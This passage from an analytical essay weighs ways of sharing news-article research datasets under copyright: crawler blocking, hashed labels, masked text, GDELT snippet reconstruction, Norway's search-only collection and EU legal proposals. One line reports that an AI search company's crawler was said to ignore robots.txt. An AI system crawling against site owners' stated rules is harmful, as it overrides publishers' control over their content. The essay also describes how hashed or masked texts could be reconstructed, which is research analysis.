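Critics can argue that link-only releases protect whoever copied the web first. A company that crawled news sites in 2022 met very few restrictions and can keep training on what it saved. About half of reputable news sites now refuse a newcomer with the same list of addresses. Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, describe a wider problem in which AI companies lock up data through exclusive deals while publishers put up defences, an arrangement that may suit both and shut out everyone else.

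The crawler counts support this view for private collections, but copying early is less of an advantage where a public copy survives. Anyone can download C4, and Common Crawl's older files are free, so a student can get much of the 2019 text that Google has. Old copies also become less useful as they go out of date. Tobitt reports that publishers at a London event heard it was "never too late" to start blocking crawlers, because chatbots need fresh pages to stay current.

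The opposite view is that a refused script shows publishers have regained control they should have had all along. They seem to use that control deliberately. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 26 reputable news sites that had given PerplexityBot, an AI search company's crawler, partial access and then blocked it completely in July 2024, the month after reports that it was ignoring robots.txt. Some of the 26 may share an owner, but the timing suggests that the blocks were a response to the reports. A script that follows current rules applies such decisions to later copies, which a full-text file can't do.

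Robots.txt is a crude control, though, because it lists crawlers rather than purposes, so a newspaper can't easily admit students and refuse companies. Longpre and colleagues found sites whose terms allowed non-commercial use but whose robots.txt shut crawlers out. They propose a standard that would let owners permit particular uses, such as search or non-commercial AI. Among sites in their 2024 data that refused at least one of the crawlers they compared, 83 percent refused Common Crawl's but only 32 percent refused the Internet Archive's. Many owners apparently had no objection to archiving then, and the blocks of 2026 came from fear of AI companies.

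Publishers' separate decisions can also unintentionally distort a rebuilt dataset. In May 2025, 48.2 percent of the reputable news sites refused CCBot, compared with 3.1 percent of sites known for misinformation. If a dataset had 1,000 articles from each group, spread evenly across the sites, a script that followed the CCBot rules would recover about 518 articles from reputable sites and 969 from misinformation sites. The misinformation sites' share would rise from 50 to 65 percent. A model trained on that copy to recognise false news would learn from a different mix of articles than the original dataset contained.

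The form of release matters most for articles that a dataset's creator collected before a newspaper restricted access to its site. If the creator publishes only links and a script to download the articles, the newspaper can block a student who runs the script, but the creator still has the original copy.

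## Sharing hashed, scrambled or access-controlled text

A dataset creator who still has the original articles can let other researchers use them without publishing the text or making everyone retrieve it from the newspaper. The creator can replace each word with a hash, scramble the articles so that nobody would read them as news, or keep them on a server where researchers can search them. All three methods rely on the original articles being hard to recover.

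### Labels attached to shortened hashes

The skeleton files from the CoNLL contests matched labels to words by position, so users needed exactly the same text as the annotators. Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing*, describe a method that tolerates small differences. It extends one that Bost and colleagues used in 2020 for dialogue from television series. The creator publishes the labels openly, with a short code in place of each word:

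1. The creator splits the text into words and punctuation marks and runs each one through SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any input into a code of 64 characters.
2. The creator keeps only two characters of each code.
3. The user, who must already have a copy of the text, does the same with that copy.
4. A program lines up the two lists by looking for long runs of matching codes, then copies the labels to the user's words.

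The second step is there because full hashes of single words are easy to look up. SHA-256 can't be reversed, but anyone can hash every word in a dictionary and compare the results. Shortening each hash to two characters leaves only 256 possible codes, so many words share each one. In the novels that Amalvy and colleagues tested, a word shared its code with about 118 others on average. That average would have been only six with three characters, and about 1,900 with one.

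Suppose a dataset labels the names in "Mayor Berg closed Hill School in June". The newspaper later adds a word and drops a capital letter, and the user has the later version. With made-up codes, the two versions line up like this:

| Published code | Published label | User's word | Code of the user's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1f | Not a name | Mayor | 1f |
| a3 | Person | Berg | a3 |
| | | abruptly | 5d |
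| c0 | Not a name | closed | c0 |
| 7e | Organisation | Hill | 7e |
| 42 | Organisation | school | 9b |
| b8 | Not a name | in | b8 |
| 06 | Not a name | June | 06 |

The program leaves "abruptly" unlabelled because the word has no counterpart in the published list. The code for "school" doesn't match the list, so the program tries "School", gets 42 and labels the word as part of the organisation's name. If the dataset had stored character positions instead, the extra word would have shifted every later label.

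Other repairs handle words that the two sides split differently, such as "runner-up", and words missing from the user's copy. A small language model predicts a missing word from the surrounding text, and the program keeps the prediction only if its code matches the missing word's code. If that fails, the program looks for the same code elsewhere in the text and uses the word that most often matched it there.

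### Results on novels and news

Amalvy and colleagues tested the method on three editions each of *Frankenstein*, *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*. They treated the earliest edition as the creator's text and the other two as copies that users might own. With the closer edition of each novel, the program correctly aligned 98.7 to 99.79 percent of the words. With the more distant editions, the error rate reached 8 percent. These were hard cases because Mary Shelley had rewritten much of *Frankenstein* by 1831, and the British *Moby Dick* was a censored version without its epilogue.

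In a 700-word article, an error rate of 1.3 percent would affect about nine words, and a rate of 8 percent would affect about 56. The errors may also fall on the words where they do the most harm. When Amalvy and colleagues applied the method to a copy of *Moby Dick* with labelled names, it got 0.82 percent of all words wrong but failed to align 3.52 percent of the names completely.

They also tried the Reuters stories from CoNLL-2003, adding artificial errors because the stories have no second edition. The program made fewer mistakes than it had on similarly damaged novels, partly because the stories are short. In the tests on novels, extra words in the user's copy did little harm, but missing or replaced words did much more. So if a news story has only had words added since it was annotated, it should keep most of its labels. Nobody has yet reported results on articles that a newspaper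 actually revised.

### How well the codes hide the text

Amalvy and colleagues argue that publishing the codes doesn't infringe copyright, because copyright protects recognisable expression and a list of codes contains none. They cite *Infopaq*, the European ruling on 11-word extracts, and *Pelham* (2019), in which the same court held that using a short sample of a recording isn't reproduction if listeners can't recognise it. They consider it enough that reversing the codes would take disproportionate effort, even if it is possible.

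In *Legal status of Derived Text Formats*, a study of German and EU law, Iacino, Kamocki and colleagues (2024) think it would be sensible to count only reconstruction that is possible with "reasonable effort", but they find no such limit in current copyright law. If someone can reconstruct the original from a published file, the file appears to count as a reproduction however much work that takes. Yet in their conclusion they consider only whether a person could reconstruct the text with trivial effort, so the point is far from settled.

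The codes may also be easier to reverse than Amalvy and colleagues suggest. They write that an attacker can narrow a code down to a set of words but can't tell which one is right. But an attacker can usually identify common words by their frequency. Anyone can compute the code for "the", and most of the other words that share it will be much rarer, so most positions with that code probably hold "the". Context helps identify the remaining words. For example, after "Mayor Berg closed Hill", few of the 119 or so candidates for the next word would make sense. A large language model could use both word frequency and context across a whole article.

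Amalvy and colleagues concede that their repair steps weaken the legal argument, because the steps could in theory help someone rebuild a text. They consider this infeasible in practice, since the repairs need a nearly identical copy to work from. However, they don't report testing whether a large language model can recover a text from the codes alone. If one can, a publisher could fairly say that the dataset's creator had published the publisher's articles in a simple cipher.

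Even if the codes are safe, they don't help a student whom a newspaper has blocked, because the student still needs the articles. They are also of little use in a training corpus, because a model learns from the words themselves.

### Masked and shuffled articles

Some creators publish deliberately damaged text instead. *NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022) describes a dataset used to study misinformation, which contains 1,778,361 articles that 361 news outlets published during 2022 and reliability ratings for most of the outlets. In articles of more than 200 words, Gruppi and colleagues replaced seven words in every 100 with the "@" sign. In shorter ones, they replaced five consecutive words in every 20. They reasoned that people were unlikely to read news in this form, although researchers could still analyse it.

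That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that free copies replace subscriptions, but a weaker one on licensing, because a company could still train a model on the remaining 93 percent of the words. Under *Infopaq*, a passage of 11 words can be protected, and the masking leaves longer passages intact. Even if the seven gaps fall evenly, about 13 words remain between gaps, and the short articles keep runs of 15.

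A commenter on a Hugging Face page about *NELA-GT-2022* reported that the dataset was "deaccessioned" at its download address. The reason is unknown, so this isn't evidence that a publisher objected to the masking.

Iacino and colleagues call masked text a derived text format, meaning a version of a text that keeps what a particular analysis needs and drops the rest. For the sentence "The council voted on Monday to close Hill School", some common formats would look like this:

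| Format | What the dataset contains | What researchers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words | The council @ on Monday to close Hill School | Most text analysis |
| Shuffled words | close Monday School The to council Hill voted on | Count words and identify topics |
| Shuffled sentences | The whole sentence, moved to another place in the article | Label or classify single sentences |
| Three-word sequences | "The council voted", "council voted on" and so on | Study phrases |

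Shuffling sentences offers little legal protection, because each sentence stays whole and many news sentences have more than ten words. Shuffling the words is much safer. Iacino and colleagues cite an experiment that failed to restore even a very short text from its scrambled words. But an article with its words shuffled can't be used to test reading comprehension, because sentences with different meanings can contain the same words, as in "The council sued the mayor" and "The mayor sued the council".

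Iacino and colleagues advise creators to avoid word sequences longer than ten words and perhaps to remove rare sequences. German courts have usually refused to protect very short texts, such as advertising slogans. But many short extracts may together reproduce a long passage, which also counts as reproduction under *Infopaq*.

Rights holders could object even to a format that hides the text well. Iacino and colleagues expect news and scientific publishers to argue that derived formats harm their sales of AI training data through deals such as *Le Monde*'s partnership with OpenAI. This argument is stronger for masked articles than for word counts, because no developer would buy word counts as a substitute for the text.

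Journalists may have a separate objection under the integrity right, which lets authors oppose distortions of their work. If masking turns "The mayor did not resign" into "The mayor did @ resign", a reader could be misled about what the journalist reported. The dataset's creator can reply that nobody is meant to read the text that way. Iacino and colleagues find this reply arguable but still see a non-negligible risk.

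### Putting GDELT's snippets back together

GDELT, the news-monitoring project, also publishes a dataset of short snippets from the articles it monitors, going back to January 2020. Each record contains one word from an article with up to seven words on either side, the article's URL, and a rough position, such as the first or second tenth of the text. The dataset was meant to let researchers see words in context, but *Free Access to World News* (Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli, 2026) comes with a program that joins the snippets into complete articles.

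The program groups the snippets by address and starts with one from the beginning of the article. It then repeatedly adds the snippet that overlaps most with the text it has built so far. If the snippets had only two words on either side, the sentence about the council would begin like this:

- The council **voted** on Monday
- council voted **on** Monday to
- voted on **Monday** to close

The last four words of the first snippet are the first four of the second, so the program adds only "to". The third snippet then adds "close". The program uses the rough positions to avoid attaching a snippet from the end of the article to the beginning. It stops when no remaining snippet overlaps.

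Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli compared 2,211 rebuilt articles from December 2023 with copies from Event Registry, a commercial news service. Their two measures score the similarity of a pair of texts from 0 to 1 and take word order into account:

| Pairs compared | Character-based similarity | Word-based similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Pairs sharing over 60% of their words | 0.92 | 0.92 |
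| Pairs sharing over 80% of their words | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The advertised similarity of "up to 95%" comes from the last row. Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli excluded pairs with less overlap because the two services might have captured different versions of an article, or one copy might have stopped at a paywall. That is a fair reason, but the filter probably also removed some of the program's own failures, since a reconstruction that broke off halfway would share fewer words with the original. They don't say how many pairs passed each filter, so the typical result probably lies somewhere between the first row and the last.

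The results were just as good for newspapers as for press releases, which companies want to spread and which made up about 40 percent of the sample. Among pairs that shared at least 60 percent of their words, the median similarity was 0.97 for *The New York Times*, at least 0.91 for *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and 1.00 for Bloomberg, all of which charge readers. The program also needs little computing power. One processor core rebuilt 6,842 Italian articles in just over an hour.

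Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli's claim that their method avoids legal restrictions is doubtful, because anyone who runs the program makes a full copy of each article and needs a legal basis for that copy, as with a reconstruction script. The program is worse for publishers than a script, because they can't stop it by blocking a crawler or deleting a page.

The experiment also weakens the case for publishing the snippets. At up to 15 words, a snippet may be long enough for copyright protection in Europe, and together the snippets nearly reproduce the full article. In the United States, the court in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) allowed Google to show snippets of scanned books. But Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, so nobody could collect a whole book through repeated searches. GDELT's overlapping snippets leave no such gaps.

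GDELT's files could even be used to undo the masking in other datasets. NELA-GT lists each article's URL, so someone could find the same article in GDELT and fill in the words that Gruppi and colleagues removed. A 15-word snippet is long enough to cover a seven-word gap. Iacino and colleagues argue that a dataset's legal status shouldn't depend on what an unrelated team has published, although a court might treat two datasets from the same team differently.

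Shorter sequences that aren't tied to particular articles are much harder to reassemble. The National Library of Norway offers sequences of one to six words from 665 million words of online news. It orders them by frequency across the whole collection, so a user can't tell which ones came from the same article.

### Norway's searchable news collection

The National Library of Norway has also made full articles searchable without distributing them. It has archived Norwegian web pages since the late 1990s, but researchers had no access to this archive, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Norwegian research infrastructure for web data (WebData)*. The library's *Web News Collection* opens part of the archive for computer analysis. It contains 1,572,655 texts from 268 publications between 2019 and 2022, including more than 11,000 in Northern Sami.

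Users can select articles by newspaper or year, count words, see which words often occur together, and display the text around a keyword. They can't download the full texts, according to *Computational History*, a course page about one of the library's programs. *Providing Web Archive News Articles as Corpus Data* (Tønnessen and Birkenes, 2025) presents the collection as a way to widen access while respecting copyright.

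This works well for a historian who wants to know whether newspapers wrote more about electricity prices in 2021 than in 2019. Each text has an identifier for its archived page and the date of the crawl, so another historian can check the count against the same version even if the newspaper has since changed the article. The tools are much less suitable for training a model, or for testing whether one can answer questions about an article, because both tasks require the whole text. NIST's research licences, by contrast, give approved users the articles themselves.

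The text around a keyword is also a snippet, so a determined user could search for one word after another and join the results, as Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli's program does. A library can limit the number of searches or withhold some passages, as Google did, but a creator can't take back a published file of snippets. Publishers that distrust the Internet Archive's API would probably want such limits before accepting a similar service for their own articles.

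The collection is a first step towards wider access in Norway. The library and its partners plan a national platform, WebData, which would give researchers secure access to archived text, images, audio and video.

### German rules on sharing research copies

Section 60d of the German Copyright Act, the research exception that LAION relied on, lets non-commercial researchers share their copies of the articles themselves, but only with a "specifically delimited circle of persons" working on joint research and with individuals who check the quality of the research. They must stop sharing when the joint work or the check is finished. A decision guide from Text+, a German consortium for research data, includes the same two groups.

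Suppose a university in Hamburg labels 5,000 news articles with colleagues in Leipzig. Both teams can work on the full text, and a journal's reviewer can examine it to check the labels. A laboratory in Munich that reads the published paper and wants to test its own model on the articles is neither a collaborator nor a reviewer. The Hamburg team could invite the laboratory to join the project, but if it invited everyone who asked, the circle of collaborators would hardly be delimited any more.

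The rule therefore works well for peer review but poorly for evaluation sets, which are useful mainly because outsiders can test new models on them years later. It also doesn't cover sharing for commercial purposes, which is a problem for projects with both university and company partners.

A German creator could combine this rule with a derived format, such as word counts or shuffled text. Iacino and colleagues conclude that the mining exceptions allow the copying needed to produce these formats. If the result no longer contains protected expression, the creator can publish it permanently. Hamburg could then give its reviewer the full articles and everyone else the labels with shuffled words. However, a label that marks a name in a sentence would lose its context.

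### A proposed right to share datasets

Drabczyk and Tarkowski want EU law to go further. In eight interviews, they found uncertainty about training and obstacles to sharing data. National rules on sharing differ, so a dataset that one partner may lawfully share can cause problems for a partner in another country. According to the study, university lawyers tend to advise against publishing the full datasets that others would need to repeat an experiment.

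An EU-funded project that was obliged to share its research results refused to supply data to one interviewee's project for model training. By contrast, after two years of negotiations, Slovenia's National Library agreed in June 2026 to let language-model developers use its digitised collection, including works still under copyright. In return, developers must give the library the datasets they make, and the library can offer them to new research projects. Those projects then don't have to repeat the work, which is the kind of duplication that troubled the HPLT team.

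Drabczyk and Tarkowski recommend giving research institutions a non-waivable right to "host, share, and republish" curated training datasets for peer review, evaluation and validation. They also want legal protection for researchers who follow standard procedures in good faith, and a public European training corpus.

The interviews are good evidence of how legal doubt affects these projects, but not of how many datasets go unpublished because of it. All the interviewees work on projects that would benefit from clearer rules, and no publisher took part. Drabczyk and Tarkowski also work for organisations that campaign for wider access to knowledge.

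The right's effects would depend on what it let an institution do. The interviewees asked for secure hosting "exclusively for scientific verification, peer review, and bias benchmarking". If only named researchers could use the text on a protected server, the system would resemble Germany's rule extended across borders, and few readers would use it in place of a newspaper. But the word "republish" in the recommendation could allow much more. An institution might put a news test set on a public website and justify this as evaluation, which would revive all the publishers' objections to full-text releases.

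Publishers would probably resist the broader version because a free public test set could cost them licence fees from AI companies, which test their models on the same sets as universities. A right that nobody can waive would also stop publishers from prohibiting such sharing by contract. The loss of fees could make the right fail the three-step test for copyright exceptions. An EU law would be more likely to pass that test if it required secure access and barred commercial users.

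One interviewee suggested a different right, to collect and republish web pages whose owners publish without advertising or access barriers and want as many readers as possible. Charities and public bodies would have little reason to object. But most newspapers depend on advertising or subscriptions, so the right would cover very little of the news that researchers want to share.
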